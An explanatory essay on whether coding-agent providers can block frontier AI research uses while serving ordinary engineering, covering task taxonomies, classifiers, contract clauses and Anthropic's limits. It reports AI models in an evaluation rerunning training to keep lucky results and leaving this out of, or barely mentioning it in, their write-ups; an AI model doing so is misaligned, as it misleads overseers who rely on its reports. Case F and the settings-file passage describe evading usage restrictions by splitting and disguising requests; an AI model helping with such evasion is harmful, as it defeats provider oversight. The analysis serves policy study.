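# Telling AI Research Uses Apart from Ordinary Software Engineering Uses of Coding Agents

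## What has to be told apart, and why anyone would try

A coding agent is an AI system that reads, writes and runs code over many steps to complete a software task. It combines a large language model, a program that takes in and produces text, with ordinary software that lets the model open files, edit them and run commands. If a user types "this page loads slowly, find out why", the model might output a request to open a file, and the software would return the file's contents. The model then proposes an edit, the software runs the project's tests and returns any error messages, and this repeats until the tests pass or a person steps in.

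The provider is the company that runs the model, and the recipient is whoever has bought or been promised access. Since the model runs on the provider's machines, the code and error messages that the agent works with pass through them too, and the provider can in principle decline some kinds of work. Companies, and lately people who draft agreements between states, face the practical question of whether a provider can decline the work that speeds up AI research while helping with everything else. This is hard mainly because building an AI model is mostly writing and running software.

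### What access is worth

Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, gets over 22 million downloads a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in Zig, a language in which programmers release memory by hand, and memory mistakes kept causing crashes. Rust, another language, rejects many such mistakes before the program runs. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how agents running a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 moved all 535,496 lines from Zig to Rust in 11 days.

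Sumner first spent about three hours with the model writing a guide to translating Zig patterns into Rust, then tried the method on three of the 1,448 files. After that, up to about 64 agents worked at once. For each piece of code, one agent wrote the translation and two others, which received only the finished change, looked for reasons it was wrong. Nothing worked at first, so the agents worked through about 16,000 compiler errors and then the failing tests, until a test suite with over a million checks passed. The port cost around $165,000 at list prices. Users later found 19 things it had broken, all since fixed.

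Sumner, who works at Anthropic, guesses that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year. The project was an unusually good fit for the tool. Gergely writes in *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* that it depended on a motivated engineer who knew the code very well, an extremely thorough test suite, and a willingness to spend a lot without knowing how it would turn out. Still, this is the kind of result a recipient hopes to get from access, and none of the work is AI research. It does superficially resemble AI research, with dozens of agents running day and night on low-level code at a six-figure cost, so a provider that judged by volume alone would have stopped it.

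### How a company builds a large language model

The work starts with data. A crawler collects web pages, and other programs remove formatting, junk and duplicates, since repeated passages waste computing time and make the model more likely to memorise them. Anthropic's system card (a long disclosure document) for Claude Fable 5 describes training data that mixes public web text, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models. The company cleaned this data by deduplication and automatic classification. Another program then splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

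Pretraining comes next, and it uses most of the data. The model is a formula with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. At each point in a text, it gives a probability to every possible next token. The training program then computes a penalty called the loss, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is 0.69 if *p* was one half and 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. The program works out which small change to each parameter would lower the loss, makes those changes, and moves to the next batch of text. Leading models go through trillions of tokens this way. By a common rule of thumb, pretraining takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token.

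A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Developers teach it to do so in post-training. They train it further on examples of good answers (fine-tuning), then have it produce answers that people or automated tests score, and adjust its parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers also evaluate models during training. Anthropic, for example, tests snapshots of a model taken at various points. Developers use results like these to judge whether a change to the training process helped.

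Two more layers of software sit underneath. The parameters of a large model do not fit on one chip, so cluster software splits the model and the data across thousands of GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that do most of the arithmetic), saves the state of the run at intervals, and restarts it when a machine fails. Below that are kernels, short chip-level routines that specify how a chip performs a single operation. Matrix multiplication is the most important of these operations. Multiplying two square tables of numbers with *n* rows each takes about 2*n*³ operations however a programmer arranges the work, but a good arrangement keeps the chip from sitting idle while numbers arrive from memory, which saves time at every step of training.

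AI research is messier than this outline suggests. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) breaks it into more than sixty tasks and calls the split into pretraining and post-training overly simple. Many of the tasks are upkeep, such as monitoring runs for problems and keeping clusters healthy.

### Two aims that pull against each other

States with leading AI companies have several reasons to share access. In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) discuss economic development, technological self-determination, and the chance to make access conditional on compliance with safety rules. *Sharing the AI Windfall* gives an example of such a trade, in which allied states get monitored access to private, cutting-edge models and in return act at home against the spread of weaponised AI. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA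 for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes an option in which a US-led partnership serves a frontier model centrally to users in every participating country, which also makes the model harder to steal.

The first aim is to keep the promise. Access is of little use if it fails whenever the work gets interesting, or if it can disappear. In June 2026 the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's newest models (Rieger, 2026, *US foreign access ban on Anthropic models puts control over AI*). It lifted the restrictions at the end of the month, according to Miller (2026) in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

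The second aim is to avoid speeding up the recipient's development of frontier models, which are those near the best that exist. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, argues that AI progress comes from computing power, data and algorithms, so a treaty that limits only chips would let progress continue through the other two, and a lasting halt must also restrict some research. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic worried about accelerating other developers whose models would pose similar risks without matching safeguards. Four months later, it built a limit on "frontier LLM development" into Claude Fable 5.

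If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* combines both aims in its preamble, which refers to preserving access to AI's benefits "even while avoiding dangers". Coding agents make the two aims harder to combine. Dennis and colleagues treat access to finished AI systems as one way of sharing benefits, and access to the resources for developing AI, including technical talent, as another. Sharing an agent that can do a year's work for three engineers does both. A state that shares one is also, in effect, supplying engineering labor, which can be used on a pretraining run as readily as on Bun.

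Strictness can also work against the second aim. The commentary *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays* argues that the restrictions of June 2026 are driving businesses and states to seek AI access that nobody else can cut off. Some states could well build their own models to get it.

Some people think the second aim is a mistake. Anthropic's Risk Report says it "isn't obvious" whether faster AI development raises or lowers risk overall. Faster development leaves less time to study systems that are capable but not yet dangerous, and less time for governments to adapt. But the report suggests that it may also preserve democracies' lead over authoritarian states, and may bring advanced AI before hardware becomes so plentiful that progress is even more abrupt. If one accepts the point about democracies, it is a reason to be selective about whom to help.

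Others call the aim self-serving. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports an objection to Anthropic's limit from Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI. He said the company would go on using its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else, so the frontier would advance anyway and the imbalance of power would grow. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, wrote in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that the limit looked far more like protecting a competitive position than like safety. In *Anthropic walks back silently nerfing AI researchers*, he argued that science depends on many independent people checking each other's ideas and cannot advance inside one company. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review of the system card on the forum LessWrong, grants that the motive may be partly competitive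 but considers the limit legitimate.

Howard's objection that such a limit is self-serving is hard to answer when a leading company acts alone. It has much less force against the agreement Scher has in mind, which would also bind the providers. OpenAI and Anthropic would have to stop frontier capabilities research and could only keep serving their existing models.

### The vocabulary of mistakes

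A provider that wants to try needs an automatic way to sort requests. A program that sorts inputs into categories is called a classifier, and an email spam filter is a familiar example.

Say that 1,000 emails arrive and 100 are spam. The base rate of spam is the share of all emails that are spam, here 10%. The filter flags 89 emails, of which 80 are spam and 9 are genuine. Each of those 9 is a false positive, a legitimate item that the classifier has flagged. Precision is the share of flagged emails that are spam, 80 out of 89, or about 90%. Recall is the share of the spam that the filter flags, 80 out of 100, or 80%.

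If the same filter runs on an inbox where only 10 messages in 10,000 are spam, it still flags 80% of the spam (8 messages) and 1% of the genuine mail (about 100 messages). Its precision drops from 90% to about 7%, although the filter hasn't changed. Low base rates reduce any classifier's precision in this way, and they are normal for a provider looking for a rare use among many ordinary ones.

Some false positives are obvious. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that in June 2026, Claude Fable 5's safety filters passed the question "What is protein?" to a weaker model. With code, false positives are often harder to identify because people first have to agree on which uses the limit covers.

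### Six test cases

An AI research use is any use of a coding agent for work that helps build or improve AI models, including engineering work. An ordinary engineering use is the use of a coding agent for any other software, data or infrastructure work. Most proposed limits target frontier model development, which is a small part of AI research. The six invented cases below vary in how closely they relate to frontier model development.

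- **Case A: the bank.** A bank downloads a small open model and fine-tunes it to sort customer complaints. The agent turns old letters into training examples, runs the training on one machine and tests the result on letters it had held back. This is post-training in miniature, so it is an AI research use, but it adds nothing to the frontier.

- **Case B: the hospital.** A hospital has a text archive full of copied and re-copied notes and wants the duplicates gone. The agent writes a program that looks for long runs of shared words. An AI laboratory might use nearly the same program on web pages before pretraining, but the hospital is not training any model.

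- **Case C: the cloud firm.** A company that rents out computers needs a scheduler for 5,000 GPUs, software that decides whose job runs on which chips and what happens when one fails. Its customers might be rendering films or training language models, and the firm may not know which.

- **Case D: the university.** Researchers train a one-billion-parameter model from scratch in order to study how models work inside. With 20 billion tokens of text, the rule of thumb gives about 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations, roughly half a day on eight of Nvidia's H100 chips. By frontier standards that is tiny. But Scher cites an analysis of the algorithmic innovations behind two well-known models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that about half had needed less than eight H100s' worth of computing to develop. The same paper notes that many ideas which do well in small experiments fail in large ones, so a small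 run is some way from a frontier result.

- **Case E: the chip start-up.** A young company tunes the matrix-multiplication routine for its new chip. Faster multiplication helps weather simulation and image recognition, and it helps language-model training at least as much.

- **Case F: the rival laboratory.** A competitor's pretraining run keeps going wrong. Its engineers strip out anything that identifies the project and give the agent a series of small tickets, perhaps over several weeks and from different accounts. One asks why a data loader repeats a batch after a restart, another why a job hangs when a machine drops out, another why a sum overflows in 16-bit arithmetic. A programmer at the bank or the cloud firm could have sent any one of them.

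A limit on using coding agents for frontier model development should stop rival laboratories without affecting banks and hospitals. People who share that aim could still disagree about whether the limit should apply to cloud firms, universities and chip start-ups.

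## Which AI research tasks look like ordinary programming

Deciding which of these cases a limit should cover requires knowing in more detail what people who build AI models do all day. In June 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, made a list of AI research tasks to track how much of the work AI systems can already do. The list also serves as a rough inventory of the tasks a restriction would have to cover or exempt.

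### An inventory of AI research

Economists who study automation usually break jobs into tasks with O\*NET, a US database of about 1,000 occupations. The closest match to a researcher at a leading AI company is "Computer and Information Research Scientists", which has 15 tasks. The first is to "analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software". That describes nearly everything a programmer does, so it can't distinguish work on a training run from work on a payroll system. Counts of AI workers have a similar weakness. *Identifying the AI Development Workforce*, from the Georgetown University research center CSET, notes that they often group roles with quite different skill requirements.

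To make the list, Epoch AI's staff reviewed earlier work and brainstormed, then grouped the sixty-odd tasks into six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyze and communicate. They split a task in two if AI might automate the halves at very different times. They tried to be especially precise about tasks that take judgment, such as deciding whether to scale up a particular post-training recipe. Each task has a rating from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the work with little or no human involvement. The staff call the list a first attempt, and the ratings are their own opinions.

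The staff considered arranging the list by stage of model development but decided against it, partly because tasks like "writing code for experiments" would have appeared in several stages. A provider therefore may not be able to tell which stage the work belongs to from the kind of help someone asks for. Many of the tasks also have names that any software company would recognize, but how closely the work itself resembles ordinary programming varies from phase to phase.

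### Deciding and designing

The first phase covers deciding what to work on, what to continue and how to allocate people and computers. Deciding which experiment to run next is also routine at an online shop that tests two versions of its checkout page. Both the shop and an AI laboratory look at the last result, guess at the cause and pick a test that could show whether the guess is right, so their requests for help would differ only in subject.

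Deciding whether to scale up a post-training recipe is more specific to AI. The team has to judge whether a gain on a small model will hold on a large one, where a single trial can occupy thousands of GPUs. The bank in case A never faces that choice because it fine-tunes only one small model.

The design phase produces engineering specifications and research ideas. A specification for a cluster scheduler could look the same at an AI lab as at the cloud firm in case C.

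Even the code for a new research idea can look like ordinary programming. *InnovatorBench*, a set of AI research tasks for testing agents, includes the design of losses and rewards. A reward is the score for a model's answer in post-training. For a model that writes code, it might be the share of tests that the code passes, and a university might grade programming homework the same way. A new loss might replace only four lines of arithmetic, and insurers that predict claims also write their own losses, for instance to penalize underestimates more than overestimates. The most important code in a frontier project may therefore be only a few lines, and it takes someone who knows the field to see that they are new.

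### Building

Building means writing code and preparing datasets. A program for a language-model experiment reads settings, loads data, repeats a calculation many times and saves its progress at intervals. A physicist's simulation has the same structure. The two differ inside the loop, where the language-model program computes a loss and adjusts parameters. But free software libraries provide the routines for this, and the bank and the university in case D would use the same ones.

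A few numbers in a settings file often determine a model's size. A request to fix the training loop could therefore look the same for a model with one billion parameters as for one with fifty billion. The code does change at the largest scales, and few teams outside the large AI developers need to write programs that split one model across thousands of GPUs.

Dataset work is even harder to classify. The hospital in case B and a laboratory cleaning web pages to train a model need nearly the same program. The laboratory has far more text, so it must spread the work over many machines, but a search engine removes duplicates from web pages at a similar scale without needing to train anything. The agent may also never process the full collection, because a programmer can have it write and test the program on a hundred sample files and then run the program elsewhere.

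Other dataset work, such as writing thousands of mathematics problems with checkable answers to train a model, has no counterpart outside AI. Such work would distinguish a laboratory from the hospital, but not always from the bank, whose agent also turns raw text into training examples.

### Running

Epoch AI divides the run phase into three parts. One is inference reliability engineering, which keeps a finished model available to its users. Engineers at companies that run large websites do this job full time, though with fewer GPUs. Another is hardware operations, the whole business of a cloud firm, which keeps a large cluster working, in use and quick to recover from failures.

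The third part, monitoring runs, mixes ordinary programming work with work specific to AI. *Infrastructure and platforms for training* describes the team behind OPT-175B, a language model that Meta released in 2022. Its members spent large parts of the day watching graphs of the run. They paused training when it became unstable, restarted it from saved copies and swapped out failing machines. A weather service running a long simulation might do all of that. When the loss looked risky, the team also lowered the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters. A weather simulation has no such setting, although lowering it only means changing one number in the code.

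Some of the vocabulary also comes from ordinary software. The same text recommends a "canary" test before a long run, which is a short run on real data to check that the loss falls. Software companies use "canary" for releasing a new version to a few users first.

Most of the job advertisement *Research Engineer, RL Infrastructure and Reliability (Knowledge Work)* would suit a payments company, apart from its references to training environments and evaluations. RL is reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that uses rewards. The duties include building dashboards, responding to incidents and breaking systems on purpose to see whether they recover. The required skills include machine learning, along with Linux, Python, load testing and on-call work.

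### Analyzing and communicating

Researchers analyze experiments, models, products in use and other people's work. Comparing two training runs takes much the same statistics as comparing two checkout pages. Evaluating a model is more specific to AI, but the bank also does it when it tests its model on letters held out of training. A laboratory runs many more tests, including some for abilities the bank wouldn't think to check, such as finding security flaws.

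Analysis can also require software that appears unrelated to AI. OpenAI's *From hypothesis to dashboard in an hour* (2026) describes how Aidan McLaughlin, a researcher at the company, used its coding agent Codex to turn training data into interactive charts. The charts revealed hidden patterns and led to new training techniques. McLaughlin needed the agent to do front-end programming, the kind that produces the visible part of a website, and only the data connected this work with AI research.

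The last phase covers findings, feedback, status reports and decisions. A project's purpose tends to be clearer in this writing than in its bug fixes, which is a problem for anyone who wants to restrict a coding agent. A request to shorten a memo is ordinary in any organization, but the memo usually includes what the project is and why it matters, while a report about a data loader that repeats a batch includes neither.

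### What OpenAI's researchers give to agents

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) offers some evidence of how much of each task agents do. It sorts the tokens that coding agents used in OpenAI's research organization under Epoch AI's taxonomy.

Research and infrastructure code was the largest category in January 2026. Every category had grown by August, notably technical help and the monitoring of runs. High-level planning was still a very small fraction of the tokens that agents produced.

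Technical help here largely means finding out why something in OpenAI's own systems doesn't work. Several teams that held office hours for researchers with broken experiments saw attendance fall, and one has stopped holding them. Posts in a main internal support channel also fell, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that received those questions instead. Most large companies have a similar support channel.

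By mid-August, agents in the research organization were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labor. The median researcher used over $600 of computing a day at list prices, and the top tenth used over $7,000.

The breakdown probably overstates engineering's share, because OpenAI counts everyone in its research organization as a researcher, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. The data also omit some usage.

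The larger problem is that tokens measure the volume of help, which may not reflect its value. Advice to drop an unpromising recipe could fit in a paragraph and save weeks on thousands of GPUs, while finding out why a job hung might require the agent to read hundreds of pages of logs. Planning could therefore provide a considerable share of the benefit while using very few of the tokens.

OpenAI's account of people's roles makes that less likely, at least for now. People still set its research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. Agents also needed steering on longer jobs. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention.

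This pattern is roughly what people in the field expected. Researchers interviewed for Epoch AI's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (2024) saw engineering as easier to automate than coming up with ideas. By May 2026, Clark was arguing in *Automating AI Research* that agents' coding skill had already automated "a major component of AI R&D". Clark co-founded Anthropic, so he has a stake in the claim, but OpenAI's figures are consistent with it.

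### Whether agents can supply the ideas

If agents help mostly with engineering, a limit that covered only research ideas would miss most of their help. One way to test whether they do is to ask an agent for a research idea and examine its answer. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes such a test, which Epoch AI calls InnovationEval.

The task was to invent a post-training method as good as one that human researchers had recently found and the models had never seen. The researchers' method was self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO), which Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues introduced in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026). Standard reinforcement learning on code or mathematics gives the model little more than a score for each attempt. SDPO uses richer feedback, such as an error message. The training program shows the model this feedback, computes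 which tokens the model now rates as more probable, and trains it to favor those tokens even without the feedback.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 each got 3,000 GPU-hours (about two weeks on eight GPUs) and no internet access. Each had to think of a method, code it, run experiments, read the results and try again. Epoch AI scored each model by how much of SDPO's gain over a strong existing method it achieved. For example, if the existing method solved 40% of problems and SDPO solved 50%, a model whose method solved 41.5% would score 15%.

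Sol achieved 15%. On a generous reading, its method reached 35%, but the method slowed training, and its advantage shrank when Epoch AI compared the methods after similar amounts of time. The gain also seems to have come from copying earlier methods. The full report, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026), reports that Fable 5 achieved 2%, which is practically no improvement.

Both models also reran nearly identical training runs and kept the lucky results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's left them out. A lab that used these agents for ideas would have to check everything they reported.

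The newer models in the follow-up tests had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, so they no longer needed to invent anything, but they still fell short of the original result. GPT-6 Astra did best by partly rebuilding SDPO. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement it and gave up after several bad experiments. Owen and Bye conclude that both having ideas and carrying them out are bottlenecks.

Agents therefore still fall short in engineering as well as in coming up with ideas. At OpenAI, they work alongside people who choose the problem and step in when something goes wrong. The Epoch AI test removed that human help, so it is good evidence that agents couldn't yet replace a research team, but weaker evidence of how much they add to one.

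Still, the results support the inference about restrictions. The SDPO paper is public, so a rival laboratory doesn't need an agent to learn the idea, but it may well need help getting the method to work on its own models and machines. That help would consist of code, experiments and debugging, which a rule against giving out research ideas wouldn't restrict.

OpenAI has many experienced researchers with more ideas than they can try, so a recipient with fewer such researchers might ask for a different mix of help.

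Researchers may also get ideas through chat rather than coding agents. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) studied over half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. Scientists exploring research directions often asked it to propose what to investigate. Those working on a specific question usually brought their own and asked for help refining it. Computer science is only one of the seven fields covered, so the study provides little evidence about frontier AI in particular. But it suggests that counting coding-agent tokens could understate AI's part in choosing ideas.

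The third qualification is that the tests go out of date quickly. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported in November that public models usually matched or beat the skilled humans they tested on coding and optimization tasks. Models were also improving on tasks that are hard to score. The same month, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six recent models met Epoch AI's standard for its own employees. On research tasks, they reused existing ideas and tended to stick with their first attempt. As of late 2026, models were still weak at coming up with new ideas, but a rule meant to last for years shouldn't depend on that weakness.

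### What everyone else does with a coding agent

A restriction that covers the engineering part of AI research will also affect many people who do no AI research. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) compares what individual customers, customers with business accounts, and OpenAI's own workers use Codex for. An automated classifier gave each request one main label based on the outcome the user wanted.

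Software production was the most common work in all three groups. People asked Codex to write, explain and test code, to set up the machines that run it, and to manage files. Building and running AI models involves plenty of each of these tasks.

None of the classifier's more than forty detailed labels is for AI research or machine learning. Its "research" category covers web searches, company documents, competitors and financial markets. The hospital's request and a laboratory's request to deduplicate web pages would both fall under data processing, whose definition mentions deduplicating. The rival laboratory's repeated batch in case F would count as bug fixing. A request to watch a training run might count as job management, along with a shop's nightly stock update.

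In the same study, workers at OpenAI, a leading AI company, used Codex relatively more for research (broadly defined), business tasks and engineering operations, while outside businesses concentrated more on code. This difference wouldn't help much in identifying AI research. The comparison is also rough, because OpenAI's figures include its lawyers and recruiters.

The contrast in intensity is sharper. In one week of June 2026, 28.6% of users at OpenAI ran five or more agents at once at some point, while about two thirds of business users never ran two at once. But outside users were also taking on bigger jobs, and the Bun rewrite shows that ordinary programming can be very intensive too.

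A second classifier in the study, which predicts each user's occupation from their requests, comes closer to identifying AI work. It labels 5% of business users and 6% of individual users as "ML/AI engineer" (ML is machine learning), and another 0.5% and 1%, respectively, as "Research engineer".

These shares don't measure AI research. The bank's programmer might well get the first label, while someone who keeps a frontier laboratory's cluster running could be labeled a "systems infra engineer". Johnston and colleagues checked the labels against job titles, but only for broad groups. In a small sample of employees, the classifier labeled more than 90% of engineers as developers of some kind, which doesn't show how well it distinguishes one kind of developer from another.

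The problem also occurs outside Codex. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) surveyed a representative sample of US workers about what they use AI for and compared their answers with measures based on chat logs. The log-based measures tended to assign too many conversations to generic activities that span many occupations. People know what job they are doing, but they don't necessarily mention it when they ask for help.

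OpenAI applied Epoch AI's taxonomy to people it already knew were working on AI research. The labels sorted their work into phases, and nobody had to determine whether it was AI research. Applying the taxonomy to all of OpenAI's customers would give much finer labels, but the hospital's duplicate finder would fit "build" and the cloud firm's scheduler would fit "run". A provider would still need a definition to justify allowing those two.

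## Defining the restricted use

A provider that wants to help the hospital and stop the rival laboratory needs a rule based on a difference between them. The rule could depend on the subject of the work, its purpose, who the user is, how large the model or training run is, or how much the work speeds up frontier development. Published limits tend to mix these criteria. In one paragraph, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 gives examples of restricted tasks, cites a contract term on competing models, and justifies the limit by a concern about the overall pace of AI development. A later heading calls the same limit "competitive use safeguards". All these descriptions fit the rival laboratory, but they can lead to different decisions about the cloud firm or the chip start-up.

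### Five ways to draw the line

A definition by subject is a list of tasks, such as writing software that splits a training run across many machines. The provider can apply it using the request and the files and error messages that the agent reads, all of which it already has, so this is the easiest definition to automate. But a list can only separate uses that look different, and much of the work at an AI laboratory looks like work elsewhere. The provider also has to decide what level of detail within a subject to restrict. The same subject covers a student who asks what distributed training is, a programmer who wants an example that runs on two GPUs, and an engineer with a fault on a 10,000-GPU cluster.

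If the rule is about purpose, the same deduplication program is allowed in a hospital and restricted in a rival's pretraining run. Such a rule is probably closest to what supporters of a limit have in mind, but only the user knows the purpose for certain. The provider can often infer it from a planning document or a project's name, but the engineers in case F have removed both. A purpose can also change. For example, a university might train a model to study it and found a company on the same code a year later.

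A definition by user restricts particular people or organizations, whatever work they are doing. Few organizations train models near the frontier, so a list of them would be short. The provider knows which account sent a request and who pays for it, but not always whom that person works for. Even with perfect information, the rule would stop a rival laboratory from using the agent on payroll software as well as on training runs, and it would miss a new laboratory that nobody had listed. The US government's suspension of foreign nationals' access in June 2026 used a definition by user. It depended on nationality, so it treated a foreign hospital and a foreign AI company alike.

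One advantage of using scale as a criterion is that it can be expressed as a number. By the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, training a model with 50 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. If a rule restricted help with any run above 10²⁵ operations, it would not cover the university's run in case D, which takes 1.2 × 10²⁰, about 80,000 times below the limit. The people planning a run know its size in advance, and the owner of the computers can estimate it from the number of chips and how long they are busy.

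The provider of the coding agent is in a worse position. It may see the figures in a settings file, since Anthropic's automated checks cover everything the model reads, including files and search results, according to the company's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. But an engineer can have the agent write and test the program with small numbers and enter the large ones afterward. Some work also has no scale of its own. For example, a matrix multiplication routine is the same whether the training run that uses it lasts an hour or three months.

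A definition by effect would restrict whatever speeds up frontier development by more than some amount. It addresses the underlying concern most directly but is by far the hardest to apply. Anthropic's effort to measure AI's effect on its own research illustrates the difficulty. One of the company's safety thresholds concerns models that could dramatically accelerate the work of large research teams. As part of its test, the company looks for a sustained doubling in the pace of its AI progress that it can attribute to AI. In June 2026, Anthropic found no such doubling from Claude Mythos 5, which is the same model as Fable 5 with fewer safeguards. It based this finding partly on an index of model capabilities, where Mythos 5 had departed from the historical trend by about as much as its predecessor.

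METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report that deals with AI research and concluded that the company's survey on model use provided little evidence about the level of risk. The survey's sample size and framing were among the problems, and METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

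METR later made its own estimate in its report "Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026". According to *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR estimated that AI sped up research inside the company by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Anthropic's factor of two falls within that range, although the two measures may not be quite the same. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic was wrong to decide that its newest model remains below the threshold.

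Specialists disagree about the effect of AI on a whole company, even when the company being studied can look at its own records. A provider judging a single request from a stranger would have to know what the stranger's laboratory will do with the answer and how long its engineers would have needed without it, which even the laboratory may not know.

### What the contracts prohibit

Providers' contracts mostly define the restricted use by purpose. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* prohibit customers from using its services "to build a competing product or service, including to train competing AI models". According to the *Provision record* from ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, the same clause bars customers from reverse engineering the services and says they may not "support any third party's attempt" at anything it restricts. The clause exempts whatever Anthropic expressly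 approves, so the definition also depends partly on who the user is.

The clause is very broad. Anthropic sells a coding agent and a design product, among other things, so a start-up that used Claude to write its own design tool might well be building a competing product, even without training a model. The range of competing products also grows whenever Anthropic launches something new. The same wording appears in Anthropic's *K12 Terms*, its contract for schools, although schools are unlikely to pretrain models.

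On paper, OpenAI and Google restrict less, because their clauses cover competing models but not other products. OpenAI's terms forbid customers to use its models' output to develop models that compete with its own. ConductAtlas' *Gemini API Terms of Service*, a summary of Google's terms for programmers, lists "competitive model development" among prohibited uses, alongside clinical and safety-critical ones.

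Even these narrower clauses leave a lot to interpretation. The bank in case A trains a model to sort complaints, but it could have paid any of the three companies to use their models instead. On the broadest reading, the bank's model therefore competes with them. A more natural reading is that a model competes only if its owner offers it to other people as a substitute. On that reading, the bank doesn't violate the clauses, and neither does the university unless it releases a model that people choose over the provider's.

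Under the third-party part of Anthropic's clause, if the rival laboratory in case F hired contractors who ran its tickets through Claude, both the contractors and the laboratory would be breaking the terms. The cloud firm is harder to classify. The clause is about helping others use Anthropic's services, and renting out GPUs doesn't in itself do that. But if the firm had Claude write a scheduler mainly for a customer that trains rival models, a lawyer could argue either way.

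Anthropic automatically enforces much less than it prohibits. It wrote in the June system card that its classifiers "narrowly target frontier LLM development" and shouldn't affect the vast majority of AI development or research. As described, they wouldn't stop the start-up with the design tool. The company also markets its models for work that is plainly AI research. Its November product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, recommends the model for running ablations (experiments that remove one component at a time to see how much it contributed) and for repeatedly adjusting a machine learning system to raise its score.

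Less evidence is available about OpenAI and Google. Understanding AI judged in June that Fable 5's safety filters were almost certainly stricter than those of any other frontier model, so the two companies were presumably relying more on the contract.

This gap between contract and enforcement makes some sense. A broad clause places little burden on a provider until it decides to act, and it can choose which cases to pursue. If it suspects that a customer is building a rival model, it can review months of use, ask questions, and wait to see what the customer releases. A classifier has to decide within seconds, on every request, from the model's input so far, so purpose is a poor basis for a filter even though it is a reasonable one for a contract.

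A contract alone mainly restrains people who intend to honor it. Anthropic gives this as a reason for adding the classifiers, because without them the limit would favor "the actors most willing to violate these terms".

Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a guide for programmers who build on its models, combines the two approaches awkwardly. When the classifier blocks a request, the programmer's software receives the label "frontier_llm". The guide explains the label in terms of purpose, as applying to requests that could help with developing competing AI models. It also warns that benign machine learning work can trigger the label, as one would expect when the classifier has to infer a request's purpose from its subject.

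### How Anthropic's task list changed

The system card released with Fable 5 on June 9, 2026 gave three examples of frontier LLM development: "building pretraining pipelines, distributed training infrastructure, or ML accelerator design" (quoted in Willison, 2026). A pretraining pipeline is the chain of programs that prepares text and feeds it to the model. An accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of machine learning.

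Anthropic originally hid the limit from users, but on June 10 it decided to make it visible (Fortune, 2026). It revised the card the next day, keeping the three examples but changing the reassurance around them. In the first version, as quoted in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic wrote that the limit wouldn't affect "the vast majority of coding work". That would be true even if the limit blocked all AI researchers, because most coding has nothing to do with AI. The revised card makes the stronger promise about AI development and research.

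By autumn, the examples had changed to include kernels and omit pretraining pipelines. Anthropic's help page, which covers Fable 5 and 5.1 and refers to error rates as of September, describes "a narrow set of frontier LLM development tasks" and lists distributed training infrastructure, accelerator design and "kernel development for certain non-standard chips".

This difference may not mean much, because both lists begin with words like "for example" or "such as", so a task can go unmentioned and still set off the classifier. The help page also calls the company's blocking safeguards in general "intentionally broad". Still, the examples are the only public guide to what is restricted. Judging by them, a team building a small pretraining pipeline had more reason to worry in June than in October, while a team writing kernels for an unusual chip had more reason to worry in October.

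The new phrase is also vague, because Anthropic doesn't list which chips are "standard." The term presumably includes Nvidia's GPUs, which many people outside AI also use to run code, and that would be a sensible reason to leave them out. It's unclear whether it also includes the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves.

The public wording is less detailed for the most recent models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, dated September 1, introduces the model's safeguards with examples from biology and cybersecurity. Its introduction no longer includes the section that listed AI tasks in the Fable 5 card. The product page for Fable 5.2 and the launch post, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), also mention safeguards in biology and cybersecurity.

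The limit may still apply to Fable 5.2. The introduction to Fable 5.1's card doesn't mention the limit, but the help page confirms that the model has it. Neither the help page nor the programmers' guide shows whether Fable 5.2 has it, because both name only earlier Fable models. A customer choosing Fable 5.2 for work on training infrastructure would have to ask Anthropic or try it.

### The six cases under five definitions

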